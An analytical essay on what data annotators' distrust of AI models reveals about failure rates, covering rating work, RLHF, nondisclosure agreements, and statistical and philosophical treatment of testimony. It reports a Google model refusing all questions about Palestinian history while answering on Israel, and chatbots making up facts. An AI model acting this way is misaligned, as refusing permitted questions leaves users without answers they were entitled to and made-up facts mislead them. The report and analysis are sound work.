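# What distrust among data annotators reveals about the reliability of AI models

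## What data annotators do and what they have said

Data annotators prepare data for artificial intelligence (AI) models and check what the models produce. An annotator may outline pedestrians in photographs, choose the better of two chatbot answers, check an answer's facts or look for questions that a model gets wrong. Developers such as Google and OpenAI hire outside companies for much of this work, and no public record shows how many people do it. The Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity guess in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025) that tens of thousands of people do it for the makers of the large general-purpose models. Worldwide counts that include every kind of data work run into the millions.

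Some annotators say they do not trust the models they work on. In November 2025 the Guardian reported that a dozen of them were warning friends and relatives about chatbots. Because annotators check answers all day, they may know how often the answers are wrong. How much others can learn from their warnings depends partly on what the work consists of and how much of it they are allowed to describe.

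### Kinds of annotation work

In labelling, the oldest kind of annotation work, the worker attaches to a piece of raw data the answer that a model should learn to give. In Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), an AFP news story, the Kenyan labeller Ephantus Kanyugi described zooming into photographs of dead bodies to trace the wounds, so that a system could learn to write autopsy reports. Dzieza (2026), in a feature for *The Verge* and *New York Magazine*, met a former online tutor who listened to conversations at a tenth of their speed and marked, to the millisecond, when each person started and stopped speaking. Someone who only labels data may never read a chatbot's answer.

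Raters work much closer to the finished product. One rater of Google's models described her routine to the Guardian's Varsha Bansal for an earlier article, *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart* (September 2025). She saw a prompt, written by a user or a machine, and two answers. She chose the answer that better fitted the guidelines and marked any violations. She also scored answers for factuality (whether they were true) and groundedness (whether they cited accurate sources). *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by the technology site 404 Media, reports that hundreds of contractors do similar work for OpenAI on real conversations. They read prompts that ChatGPT users have typed, summarise what each user seems to want, and then rate and criticise a set of answers.

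Other annotators write the ideal reply to a prompt, which the trade calls a "golden output". Some write the rubric, a checklist of what a good reply must contain, or record each step they took to reach the ideal reply so that a model can imitate the reasoning. Annotators may also write prompts based on their old profession. Digital Today, citing an April 2026 Business Insider story, described an OpenAI project on which 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers, from livestock farmers to pilots, wrote the kind of requests they would once have made to a colleague.

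In an adversarial task, the annotator has to write a prompt that makes the model fail, called a "stumper". Dzieza quotes a worker who found this much harder than it sounds because models fail in odd places. For example, a model that can solve advanced physics problems may still tell a traveller to change between train lines that do not connect. A former worker for Outlier, a platform that Scale AI owns, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that some tasks had a two-hour limit and paid nothing if the worker had not made the model fail by then.

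Ratings can enter a model's training through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer has the model produce two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks one. From many such picks the developer builds a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. The developer fits the scores to predict the picks. If answers A and B score r(A) and r(B), the usual formula puts the probability that a rater prefers A at 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of two points means about 88%. The developer then adjusts the first model, over many rounds, towards answers that score higher, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its original version. This method uses only the rater's pick. If both answers are false, the rater still picks one, and the developer fits the reward model to score that answer higher than the other.

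That weakness partly explains the newer work on rubrics. According to Dzieza, training on people's grades produced chatbots that sounded clever but were still too unreliable to be useful. Programming was the exception, because a computer can run code to check whether it works. Developers now pay lawyers, bankers and teachers to write criteria exact enough to serve as a test in fields without such a check.

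### Vendors and nondisclosure agreements

Developers get annotators through at least one vendor, a contractor or platform that supplies the workers. Respondents to the union's survey named 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize. GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese group Hitachi, employs some of Google's raters itself and gets others through at least seven staffing firms, according to AWU-CWA and TechEquity. Other platforms, including Mercor, Surge and Outlier, recruit people with professional credentials, and Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports rates there of $150 an hour and more. GlobalLogic's raters started at $16 an hour, and a Venezuelan labeller in Colombia told AFP that she earned between 5 and 25 US cents a task.

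Nondisclosure agreements apply throughout the AI supply chain. Workers often do not learn whose model they are improving; managers on Mercor's projects refer to "the client" and give each project a codename. Workers who find out are not allowed to tell even a colleague. One Mercor agreement let people say little more than that they provided expertise in a particular field to a leading AI lab. The workers Dzieza interviewed were so afraid of being fired that they invented codenames for the codenames when posting in public forums. A project called Raven, for example, became Poe. Workers well beyond the United States face similar restrictions. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, describes user agreements that forbid data workers from disclosing anything they see, and Kenya's Data Labelers Association is campaigning against such clauses, according to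 404 Media.

This secrecy limits what the public can learn from annotators. An annotator can tell a reporter that a model is unreliable, but she cannot easily hand over the prompts, the answers and a count of the bad ones. She may not know which model produced the answers, let alone which version. The public therefore hears mostly opinion and anecdote, often anonymous, and a vague account does not mean that the annotator has little evidence.

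### The Guardian's article of November 2025

Bansal's second article, *Meet the AI workers who tell their friends and family to stay away from AI*, draws on a dozen raters who had worked on Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and other models, some of them obscure. They told her they had learned on the job how chatbots and image generators work and how wrong the output can be. Some now urge people close to them to avoid generative AI altogether, and others teach them to use it cautiously.

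Krista Pawloski works on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where businesses and researchers post small online tasks. One of her tasks was to mark tweets as racist or not. She was about to mark one as harmless when she looked up an unfamiliar word and found that it was a racial slur. She began to wonder how many other racist tweets she and the thousands of people doing similar work had missed. She worries about how such human errors in the data affect the models that use it. She stopped using generative AI, tells her family to avoid it and does not let her teenage daughter use ChatGPT. She also suggests a more direct way to test the models, advising people she meets to ask a chatbot about a subject they know very well and see what it gets wrong.

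A woman who rates AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its search results, was most troubled by medical questions. She had seen colleagues approve health answers uncritically, and she had to assess such answers herself without medical training. She uses AI as little as she can and has forbidden her ten-year-old daughter to use chatbots, because she thinks the girl must first learn to think critically to be able to tell a good answer from a bad one. Another Google rater, who had signed a nondisclosure agreement, said she would not trust any fact from a chatbot without checking it. She also objected that people with little knowledge were judging medical and ethical answers. Colleagues joked that chatbots would be great if they stopped lying, according to a tutor who had worked with Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok.

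The most detailed account of a model failing came from a man with a history degree who had begun rating for Google early in 2024. About six months in, while working on adversarial tasks, he asked the model about the history of the Palestinian people. It gave no answer, however he phrased the question, but it gave a long answer about the history of Israel. He said that the raters reported this and that nobody at Google seemed to care. His larger complaint was that he thought raters' feedback was too poor for any model to learn from properly. He avoids generative AI and has advised family and friends not to buy phones with AI built in, to resist updates that add it and to tell it nothing personal. The incident is specific and serious, but it involves one subject and one model, and he found it because his task was to look for weaknesses.

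Brook Hansen, who has done data work since 2010 and also uses Mechanical Turk, was the only one to say that she distrusts the companies that build and sell generative AI but not the idea itself. Her main reason is how the companies treat the people who train it, who get vague instructions, hardly any training, and time limits that nobody could meet. She and Pawloski have taken their concerns to a conference of school board members in Michigan.

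Bansal also quotes outsiders. Alex Mahadevan, who runs a media literacy programme at the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, took the raters' distrust as a sign that companies put speed ahead of careful checking and probably ignore raters' feedback. Adio Dinika of the Distributed AI Research Institute said that people who have seen how AI systems are built come to see them as fragile rather than futuristic. Bansal also cites an audit of chatbots by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources.

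Google replied that ratings are one of many aggregated measures of how well its systems work and do not directly alter its algorithms or models. Amazon replied that Mechanical Turk workers choose their own tasks and can read the details before accepting, and that the businesses posting the tasks set the time, pay and instructions. If Google is right, that weakens the history graduate's argument that bad ratings must make a bad model. Google's reply does not address what the raters said about the answers they rated, and neither company gave an error rate.

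Bansal had reported the same pattern in September. Most of the ten GlobalLogic workers in that article avoided chatbots or blocked AI summaries, and many discouraged family and friends from using them. One was not much surprised when AI Overviews told a user to put glue on pizza. He said raters had seen "a lot of crazy stuff that probably doesn't go out to the public".

### What other annotators have said

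Annotators who spoke in 2026 are a more mixed group. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) interviewed a contractor who has rated answers for several AI companies and who reported either choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst answer. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of others were rating too. Another contractor, who had lost the job for having AI do part of it, said they found no joy in the work. Mercor, which had hired two of the people Cox interviewed, said that its contracts prohibit using chatbots on projects and that it removes anyone it catches.

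Annotators can be hostile to the AI industry without making a claim about model errors. In *training day*, Salomons (2026) looks back on half a year of part-time annotation and objects to the word "training", which he thinks makes the mass copying of other people's writing sound like schooling. He thinks AI companies have broken the law, but he does not discuss how often their models are wrong.

Some annotators like the job. Katya, a former journalist who took work from Mercor when she was short of money, enjoyed writing prompts and rubrics and had fun with the models. She complained to Dzieza about projects that disappeared without warning and came back at lower pay. A screenwriter on the same platform said that the working conditions worried her more than the AI did. A third worker's target time for writing a stumper, a question that chatbots could not answer, had fallen from eight hours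 to three and a half. She trusted ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot enough to ask them for help writing these questions.

The four freelance journalists in the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* come closest to contradicting the Guardian's dozen raters. None of them rejected AI. They said that working on the technology had made them more comfortable with it as a lasting tool, and two thought it well suited to routine copy such as sports scores. Yet they also described its faults. Khaleda Khan spent much of her six months at xAI tracing how Grok had reached its answers and correcting facts it had made up. Bettina Blass, who wrote the rules for a German editing tool, called AI prone to bias, errors and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). These journalists had noticed the same sort of fault as the Guardian's raters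 but had a different attitude to AI, which suggests that attitude alone is a poor guide to how many faults a person has seen.

Others fear that the models will become good enough to replace them. Katie Williams, a video editor who captions and rates clips for Mercor, jokes with friends that she is training AI to take her job, according to Futurism.

### The inference from distrust to failure

Anyone who cites the Guardian's raters as evidence that chatbots are unreliable is relying on an argument, though people rarely set it out. In full it runs:

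1. Annotators see many model outputs.
2. They can judge whether those outputs are right.
3. The annotators who speak in public are typical of annotators in general.
4. The outputs that annotators see resemble the ones that ordinary users get.
5. Therefore the models fail often in ordinary use.

The argument also depends on the assumption that the distrust comes from the models' outputs. That is plainly true of the rater who checks every fact. But Hansen's distrust comes largely from how companies treat their workers, and a person could share it while working on a model that was nearly always right.

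## What annotators distrust, and what a failure rate measures

Brook Hansen distrusts AI companies mainly because of how they treat workers. That reason would be the same whether the models she worked on got one answer in a thousand wrong or one in three, so nobody can infer a model's failure rate, the share of its outputs that are wrong, from her view.

We can apply the same test to other annotators by asking whether their complaints would remain if the model never made a mistake. Their public statements concern five things: the accuracy of answers, the quality of the training data, the motives of the companies, the effects of AI on society, and the use of AI by children or relatives.

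### Five objects of distrust

Complaints about accuracy would disappear if the model were perfect. The Google rater who checks every fact from a chatbot has this kind of complaint, as does Khaleda Khan, who corrected facts that Grok had made up. A GlobalLogic worker on a Google project told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the models were unreliable and not ready for release, and advised people to "double-check everything they tell you". This is direct testimony about model failures, but it doesn't include a count of them.

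Tahlia Kirk, a technical writer at Accenture who works on Google projects, came closer to giving a number. She said it felt as if her team spent a quarter of the day on complaints about quality errors, because the client wanted proof that its AI tool, not the writers, had made them. Her estimate doesn't show what share of documents had errors, since a few errors can take up many hours if each is slow to trace through a document's history.

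Krista Pawloski's worry about the slur she nearly missed is about the training data, and so is the history graduate's view that raters' feedback is too poor for a model to learn from. Andrew Lauzon, a GlobalLogic rater, has said he was instructed to ask Gemini when he did not know something, because proper research took too long. Bad data may well produce a bad model, but that is a further claim about cause and effect, and a developer might catch the bad ratings before they did harm.

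Hansen is not alone in directing her distrust at the companies. *I spent 18 months training generative AI* (The Spinoff, 2025) is a first-person account by a worker who wrote questions about images, and model answers to them, for an annotation company. The pay started at US$40 an hour and fell to $25, then to about $14 once the time allotted for a task had run out. The article concludes that people should fear the billionaires who control AI, not AI itself, and does not discuss how often the models were wrong. Generative AI had horrified and fascinated the worker before the job began, so at least some of the hostility cannot have come from the work. A senior rater at another vendor, Bravens, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that AI was great but the treatment of workers was dehumanising.

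The union's survey of 160 US data workers also covered AI's effects on society. It found that 74% were concerned about AI's part in spreading disinformation, 60% about job losses, 54% about surveillance and 47% about the suppression of free speech. These percentages don't measure how often models are wrong. Someone who opposes surveillance has more to fear from accurate facial recognition than from software that makes mistakes. People who expect a model to take their job often think it will be good at the job. Kirk, however, considers the AI tool much worse than her team and still expects to lose work to it, because the company seems willing to accept lower quality to save on pay. Concern about disinformation is harder to classify, because a chatbot can spread falsehoods by getting facts wrong or by competently writing what a propagandist asks for.

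Bans on children's use of AI tend to have several motives. The woman who rates AI Overviews wants her ten-year-old to learn to think critically first, and an accurate chatbot could hinder that as easily as an inaccurate one. Privacy is another possible motive. Brookings (2026), a US think tank, warns in a tip sheet that AI companions, chatbots designed to act like friends or romantic partners, are known for collecting large amounts of personal data. A parent could reasonably forbid such a chatbot even if it never got a fact wrong.

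Many annotators distrust more than one of these things. Only one of the history graduate's several complaints, the one about the model's refusal to answer, bears directly on a failure rate.

Distrust among the wider public is similarly mixed. Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues (2025), in *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?*, analysed 230,576 posts about generative AI from 39 Reddit forums. They divided distrust into seven dimensions: unreliability, incompetence, deception, unfamiliarity, opaqueness, dishonesty and malevolence. Unreliability and incompetence concern performance, and the definition of deception includes hallucinations. People could distrust a model in the other four ways even if it were always right. Still, performance and usability dominated the discussion, and personal experience was the most common reason for trust or distrust. This gives some support to treating distrust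 as a report of errors, but less in the case of annotators, who may also resent their pay and managers.

### Trust as belief and trust as reliance

Even distrust that is purely about accuracy can mean either believing that the answers are often wrong or refusing to act on them. Researchers usually call the attitude trust and the behaviour reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of how people use AI advice. In this literature, reliance is appropriate when people accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. High trust does not guarantee appropriate reliance, and people may have to rely on a system they do not much trust.

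According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers think that trust is reliance plus something else, though they disagree about what. Trust leaves a person open to betrayal, whereas a climber who relies on a rope is not betrayed if it snaps. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) argues that to trust or distrust someone is one way of treating them as a person, and leaves open whether an AI system could ever be one. On this view, Hansen's distrust of companies is distrust in the full sense, while the question about a chatbot may only be whether to rely on it. For thinking about failure rates, it is enough to distinguish trust as belief, which is a person's estimate of the probability that an answer is right, from trust as reliance, which is acting on the answer without checking it.

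How much people use a source often doesn't match how accurate they think it is. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) had eight graduate students in computer science compare human and AI explanations of electrical engineering. The students respected their teaching assistants' knowledge but avoided asking them for help, for fear of looking incompetent. They doubted the AI's accuracy but used it heavily. One called it terrible at maths but said it was the only option for someone stuck at two in the morning.

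Eight students is a small sample, but a much larger survey of programmers found a similar pattern. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reported growing use and falling trust among more than 49,000 developers. According to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping*, 84% used AI tools or planned to, and 46% did not trust their accuracy. If the same people answered both questions, at least 30% used or planned to use tools whose accuracy they did not trust. Some annotators rely on AI too. Cox reported that multiple contractors working on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do the training. They could have used it without believing it was accurate, because it could save them time while its mistakes mostly affected someone else.

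### When avoiding a model is reasonable

Whether to rely on an answer depends on the stakes as well as on the chance of error. Let p be the probability that the answer is right, B the benefit of acting on a right answer and C the cost of acting on a wrong one. Both B and C are relative to what the person would have done without the model. Relying on the answer is worthwhile only if

p × B > (1 − p) × C.

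The chance that the answer is wrong is 1 − p, so the condition holds only if the failure rate on questions of that kind is below B / (B + C).

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot for the name of an actor in an old film. A right answer is worth one unit to her, and a wrong one mildly embarrasses her, a loss of about one unit. The limit is 1/2, so she gains on average from any model that is wrong less than half the time. Then suppose she asks whether she can safely take two medicines together. A right answer saves her a call to the pharmacist, which is also worth one unit. A wrong one could put her in hospital, which she counts as a loss of 999 units. The limit falls to 1 in 1,000. If the model is right 99 times in 100, her average gain from right answers is 0.99 units and her average loss from wrong ones is 9.99, so she should call the pharmacist.

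The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how little a person's avoidance of a model reveals about how often she thinks it is wrong. This woman would sensibly use a model for film trivia even if she thought it was wrong 40% of the time, and avoid one for questions about medicines even if she thought it was wrong only 1% of the time.

People can tolerate fewer failures when errors are hard to notice. A pharmacist who asked the same question might spot 99 of every 100 wrong answers before acting on them. If the ones she spots do no harm, the average harm from a wrong answer falls from 999 units to about 10, and she can tolerate a failure rate of about 9%. The patient, who spots none, can tolerate only 0.1%. The AI Overviews rater is closer to the patient's position than to the pharmacist's, so her caution about medical answers would make sense even if few were wrong.

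Checking every answer, as the GlobalLogic worker advised, is a middle course between relying on the model and avoiding it. If the check catches every error, the model is worth using when p × B is greater than the effort of checking. Looking at a cited page may take almost no effort. But when checking takes as much effort as finding the answer from scratch, even a very accurate model saves none.

For some people B, the benefit of a right answer, is zero or less. Suppose a mother bans her daughter from using chatbots because she thinks the girl loses practice in thinking whenever a chatbot supplies the answer. To her, even a right answer does harm. Even a failure rate of zero would not change her mind, so her ban is not evidence that the failure rate is high.

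The condition does not justify every kind of avoidance. Applied to each question, it would usually permit asking about old films but not about medicines. Someone who avoids chatbots altogether may think they are wrong very often, object to the companies, or prefer a simple rule to judging each question. Warnings can also make people avoid AI more than the evidence justifies. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of how to communicate the risks of AI health answers, cites earlier research suggesting that lower trust may lead people to avoid AI entirely without making them better at deciding when to rely on it.

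### The parts of a failure rate

A failure rate has a definite meaning only when its author states what counts as an error, what unit is being counted, which prompts the model received, which version of the model answered them, and when. "Chatbots are wrong 12% of the time" leaves out nearly all of this. For a complete statement, the author could write that in March a named version of a chatbot made at least one false statement, judged against a named medical reference, in 12% of its answers to 1,000 health questions typed by users.

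A model's failure rate can depend entirely on what counts as an error. The history graduate's model would not answer his questions about the history of the Palestinian people. Its failure rate on those questions is zero if only false statements count as errors, but 100% if failing to give a useful answer also counts.

Medical answers raise the same difficulty. An evaluator in Arkansas told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a model had suggested ginkgo, a herbal supplement, to control tardive dyskinesia, a disorder of involuntary movements that antipsychotic drugs can cause. The evaluator called the model's claim "completely false". But the American Academy of Neurology's guidelines recommend ginkgo for tardive syndromes and give it the same grade of evidence as the drug clonazepam, according to *Therapeutic Perspective on Tardive Syndrome with Special Reference to Deep Brain Stimulation*. *A Systematic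 Review and Meta-Analysis of Ginkgo biloba in Neuropsychiatric Disorders* describes a trial in 157 patients with schizophrenia. After 12 weeks, 51.3% of those taking ginkgo extract had improved by at least 30% on a scale of involuntary movements, compared with 5.1% on a placebo.

*Tardive dyskinesia in Asia*, however, reports that later studies have not replicated the findings of a Chinese study of ginkgo. *Clinical practice guidelines for the treatment of tardive dyskinesia in Europe* examined 31 documents from five countries and found only five recommendations to add a drug: three for tetrabenazine, one for amantadine and one for buspirone. A rater could therefore accept the suggestion of ginkgo using the American guidelines but mark it as unsupported using the European documents. The word "control" may be too strong by either standard, since nearly half the patients taking ginkgo in the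 trial did not improve by 30%. The evaluator also feared that patients would treat themselves and put off seeing a doctor, which is a risk whichever guideline is right.

Counting errors per answer instead of per claim can change the failure rate just as much. Suppose a model gets 5% of its claims wrong and a typical answer contains ten claims. If errors are independent, the chance that all ten claims are right is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 0.60, so about 40% of answers contain at least one error. A developer who reports 95% accuracy and a rater who finds errors in 40% of answers may be describing the same model.

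Real errors may not be independent. A model that misunderstands a question may get all ten claims in its answer wrong. If every error came in such a cluster, only 5% of answers would contain any. If no answer contained more than one error, half of all answers would contain one. A 5% error rate per claim could therefore mean that anywhere from 5% to 50% of answers are faulty.

A model's failure rate depends on the prompts it is given, since it can do well on recipes and badly on train connections. The rate that matters to ordinary users is the deployment failure rate, the rate over the prompts they send. Using a rate from any other set of prompts in its place requires justification.

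Version and date matter because developers keep changing their models. The history graduate encountered the refusals around the middle of 2024, and Google has long since replaced the model he was using. Even an unchanged model can become less accurate as the world changes. If it names the holder of a public office from its training data, its answer becomes wrong when someone else takes over. Annotators who do not know which model they are rating cannot report its version, and often cannot usefully compare it with an earlier one.

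### Answers on which competent annotators disagree

Some answers have no single correct rating. For example, no reference book can settle which of two polite replies is kinder. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) draws on a review of 132 publications and interviews with ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. It traces annotation problems to five sources: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the identity of the annotator. Pawloski's near miss with the slur was an error, because a dictionary could settle it.

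Annotation teams often treat agreement among annotators as a sign that a label is right. Harvey and colleagues object that annotators can agree because they all misread the instructions in the same way or share a false assumption. Five raters without medical training might all approve a dangerous answer. But a rater can sometimes recognise a wrong answer without knowing the right one. In one of the paper's examples, a person can tell that a photograph of a tree does not show a strawberry without knowing its species.

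*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers, argues that developers lose information when they treat disagreement as noise. It cites research in which annotators were more likely to flag hate speech when it targeted their own racial group. A majority vote would record the minority's judgment as a mistake. The review also describes workers in insecure jobs who give the label they think the client wants, because an honest disagreement could cost them money. A former Outlier worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that managers called the projects objective when they were subjective. The worker, an expert in business, once had a response marked down by someone who was not.

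Their argument is strongest for questions of offence, tone and fairness, and weaker for questions of fact. If two raters disagree about the boiling point of a liquid at a given pressure, at least one is wrong, and averaging their opinions would not help.

Annotators can disagree often, even on a task that sounds simple. Pessianzadeh and colleagues asked five people to judge whether each of 2,690 Reddit posts expressed trust in generative AI, distrust, both or neither. They discarded posts on which no three annotators agreed and kept 2,227 after quality control. All five annotators agreed on only 25% of those.

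When raters disagree about errors, the failure rate depends on the rule for combining their judgments. Suppose five raters mark 100 answers. All five reject 4, exactly three reject another 6, exactly two reject another 10, and none rejects the rest. The failure rate is 4% if an error requires a unanimous vote, 10% if it requires a majority and 20% if one objection is enough. One rater may have rejected all 20 of these answers and another only 4. The first would tell their family that the model was wrong a fifth of the time, and the second would say it was hardly ever wrong. On questions of taste or offence, both raters could be honest and competent.

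## When an insider's distrust is evidence

Two honest raters can work on the same model and form opposite opinions of it. A relative who hears from only one of them has to judge how much to infer from that rater's opinion. Statisticians use the likelihood ratio for this, which is the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if a rival hypothesis is true. When the ratio is 1, the observation doesn't help in choosing between the two hypotheses.

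### Distrust in a random sample

Suppose 60% of annotators would distrust a model if it were unreliable, and 20% would if it were reliable. A researcher picks one annotator at random and finds that she distrusts the model. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 in favour of the model being unreliable. If the researcher had previously put the probability of unreliability at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, multiplying those odds by 3 gives 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%.

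If the researcher picks ten annotators at random and six distrust the model, the evidence is much stronger. Each of the six multiplies the ratio by 3, and each of the other four multiplies it by 0.4 / 0.8, or one half. The result is 3^6 × (1/2)^4, or about 46, which raises the listener's 20% to about 92%. If only three of the ten had distrusted the model, the ratio would have been about 0.2, which favours "reliable" by nearly 5 to 1. An article that quoted only those three would give readers the opposite impression.

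The 60% and 20% are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. Some distrust has a ratio of exactly 1 because it has nothing to do with errors, such as Brook Hansen's distrust of companies that treat workers badly. Annotators might also come to distrust almost any model because they spend their days looking at its mistakes. If 95% would distrust an unreliable model and 90% a reliable one, distrust from ten out of ten annotators would give a ratio of only 1.7.

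A likelihood ratio compares two hypotheses, here that a model is "unreliable" and that it is "reliable", and whoever uses it has to say what failure rates those words stand for. It doesn't give the model's failure rate. Estimating that from the share of annotators who distrust the model would require a study of how much annotators distrust models whose failure rates are already known.

### Distrusters whom a reporter has found

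A reporter writing about distrust looks for annotators who feel it rather than picking them at random. Suppose 20,000 annotators work on a developer's models. She has 12,000 possible interviewees if 60% distrust the models, 4,000 if 20% do, and 200 even if the models are good and only 1% do. A persistent reporter will almost certainly find twelve in any of these cases, so finding them barely helps tell the cases apart (the likelihood ratio is close to 1). It rules out only the possibility that hardly anyone distrusts the models.

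Slate Star Codex's *Cardiologists and Chinese Robbers* (2015) shows how a list of true stories can mislead. It opens with many real cases of cardiologists who committed fraud, harassment and worse, then explains that the author picked the profession more or less at random and knows of no evidence that cardiologists are less ethical than anyone else. There are so many cardiologists that a motivated writer can always fill a page with such cases. The essay also points out that the same number of stories about police brutality implies a rate five times lower if a country has 500,000 officers than if it has 100,000. Readers of stories about annotators can't work out a rate either, because they don't know how many annotators there are.

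We don't know how many people the reporter had to ask. If she approached annotators at random, she would need to ask about 20 to find twelve who distrust the models when 60% feel that way, about 60 when 20% do, and about 1,200 when 1% do. Under the invented percentages above, finding twelve among 20 random annotators would be about 2,000 times as likely if the models were unreliable as if they were reliable. Finding twelve among 60 would be overwhelming evidence that the models were reliable. Even knowing how many people she approached would not settle the matter, because the people who answer a reporter differ from those who don't.

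### What the speakers report

Even if a reporter was bound to find twelve people who distrust AI models, what they told her may still be informative. The history graduate said that a model refused questions about Palestinian history. An honest rater would be very unlikely to say this if the model had answered them normally, so his report is evidence of the refusals whether or not the other eleven people distrust the model.

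A rater's count of false answers could be stronger evidence than a dozen warnings, even if a reporter chose her because she distrusted the model. Suppose she had scored 400 randomly chosen answers and correctly marked 90 as false. If the model gave false answers 5% of the time, a typical rater would see about 20 in 400, and the unluckiest of 20,000 raters would see about 40. Even if the reporter had found the unluckiest rater, chance could not explain 90, so the model's failure rate on those prompts would have to be well above 5%. Unfortunately, nondisclosure agreements make such counts hard to publish.

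Without it, the public has to decide whether to believe the raters or the company. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers how a layperson can choose between two supposed experts who disagree. He lists five sources of evidence: the arguments each gives, how many other experts agree, what third parties think of their competence, their interests and biases, and their track records. Most of these are hard to get here. The public has seen little evidence from either side. Google has an interest in people trusting its products. A rater may resent the pay, but she also risks her job by speaking, which is some reason to think she means what she says. A track record might help most, but a rater who speaks anonymously cannot build one.

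### Shared causes

Goldman also doubts that laypeople should always be swayed by how many people agree. If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, their agreement adds no support to his opinion. Similarly, a rumour doesn't become more credible when more people repeat it if they all heard it from the same source.

Annotators' opinions can have shared causes. They may work for the same vendor, read the same forum, belong to the same union or have seen the same news story about glue on pizza. Hansen and Krista Pawloski both use Mechanical Turk and took their concerns to the same conference. The ten workers in Varsha Bansal's September article all worked for GlobalLogic. Colleagues may also have seen the same bad answers, in which case each has real evidence, but much of it overlaps.

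Statisticians express this loss as an effective sample size. Averaging n independent estimates divides the variance, a standard measure of random error, by n. If the errors of every two estimates have a correlation of r, averaging divides the variance only by

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r).

Twelve people with a correlation of 0.5 count as 12 / 6.5, or about 1.8, independent people. A thirteenth would add only about 0.01, and the total would never exceed 1 / r, which is 2, however many people joined. At a correlation of 0.1, twelve people would count as nearly six.

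Here, r is the correlation between annotators' opinions that would remain if the model's quality were fixed. Annotators who each caught a model making things up would also agree, but because of the model, which is the kind of agreement a listener hopes to find. Nobody can work out r from a newspaper article, and the formula is only a rough guide when opinions come as "trust" or "distrust" instead of as numbers. Still, correlation has a large effect. If twelve randomly chosen annotators all distrusted a model and had formed their opinions independently, the likelihood ratio would be 3^12, or more than 500,000. If they counted as 1.8 independent people, it would be about 8.

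Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, analysed this problem for estimates whose errors follow a joint normal distribution. They found that dependent sources provide as much information as a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limits on the precision of the combined information "tend to be remarkably low". Someone collecting annotators' opinions should therefore prefer a few people from different vendors, projects and countries to many from one office.

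### Standpoint theory

An annotator's position may also give her knowledge that people higher up lack. The best-known version of this argument is standpoint theory, which feminist scholars began to develop in the 1970s from Marx's ideas about class. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* names Dorothy Smith, Nancy Hartsock and Patricia Hill Collins among its main figures. They wanted research to begin from women's lived experience, particularly of caring work.

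In *Why Standpoint Matters*, Wylie (2003) describes the theory's central idea as an "inversion thesis": people whom a society marginalises may know some things better than the people it favours. Her main illustration is Blanche, a black housecleaner in Barbara Neely's novel *Blanche on the Lam*, who works for a rich white family that is hiding a murder. The family talks in front of her as if she weren't there. She cleans up their messes, empties their rubbish, and checks her suspicions with a friend who hears what other domestic workers know. Her living depends on judging character quickly, and she has no reason to want the family's version of events to be true. She works out what happened before the authorities do.

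Raters have some of the same advantages. They see answers that the public may never see, they compare notes with colleagues, and few of them gain anything by believing a company's advertising. Blanche is fictional, so her success illustrates the argument but isn't evidence for it. Wylie's real example is archaeology, where women entering a male-dominated field raised questions about gender that it had neglected. Nearly half of the people at the first conference on the subject, in 1989, disavowed any affiliation with feminism. Wylie thinks being in an unusual position can help people notice things even if they have no political theory about that position.

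Standpoint theorists claim less than their critics often suppose. According to Wylie and Sismondo's *Standpoint Theory*, the most controversial claim is that some social positions can produce a privileged perspective, "not merely another perspective". But Wylie says that everyone in the debate rejects the idea that marginalised people automatically know better. She distinguishes a social location, which a person occupies, from a standpoint, which people achieve by thinking critically about how their position affects what they and others know. On this account, working as a rater gives someone a social location, but whether they know more than others about a particular question still has to be shown.

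Harding (1993), in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, is more explicit about the limits. She argues that the lives of marginalised people supply the problems and research agendas but "not the solutions", which researchers may have to look for elsewhere, including among policymakers. She considers starting from those lives necessary but not sufficient for the greatest objectivity. She recommends starting there because scientists are fairly good at removing biases that differ between observers, which repeated experiments expose, but have no comparable method for biases that nearly all of them share.

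This describes well what annotators can contribute to testing a model. If nobody writing a developer's test questions thinks to ask about the history of the Palestinian people, running the test a thousand times will not show that the model refuses to answer. The history graduate did think of it, and on Harding's view his report is an excellent reason to test the model on that subject and others like it. Those tests would then measure the failure rate.

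### Workers' inquiry and epistemic authority

Miceli, Dinika and colleagues (2025) apply similar ideas to data work in *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers’ Epistemic Authority in AI Research*. They argue that data workers should lead research on their own work instead of serving as its subjects. They use "epistemic authority" to mean workers' standing as experts on their own experience. In Bansal's article, Adio Dinika also commented on the raters' distrust.

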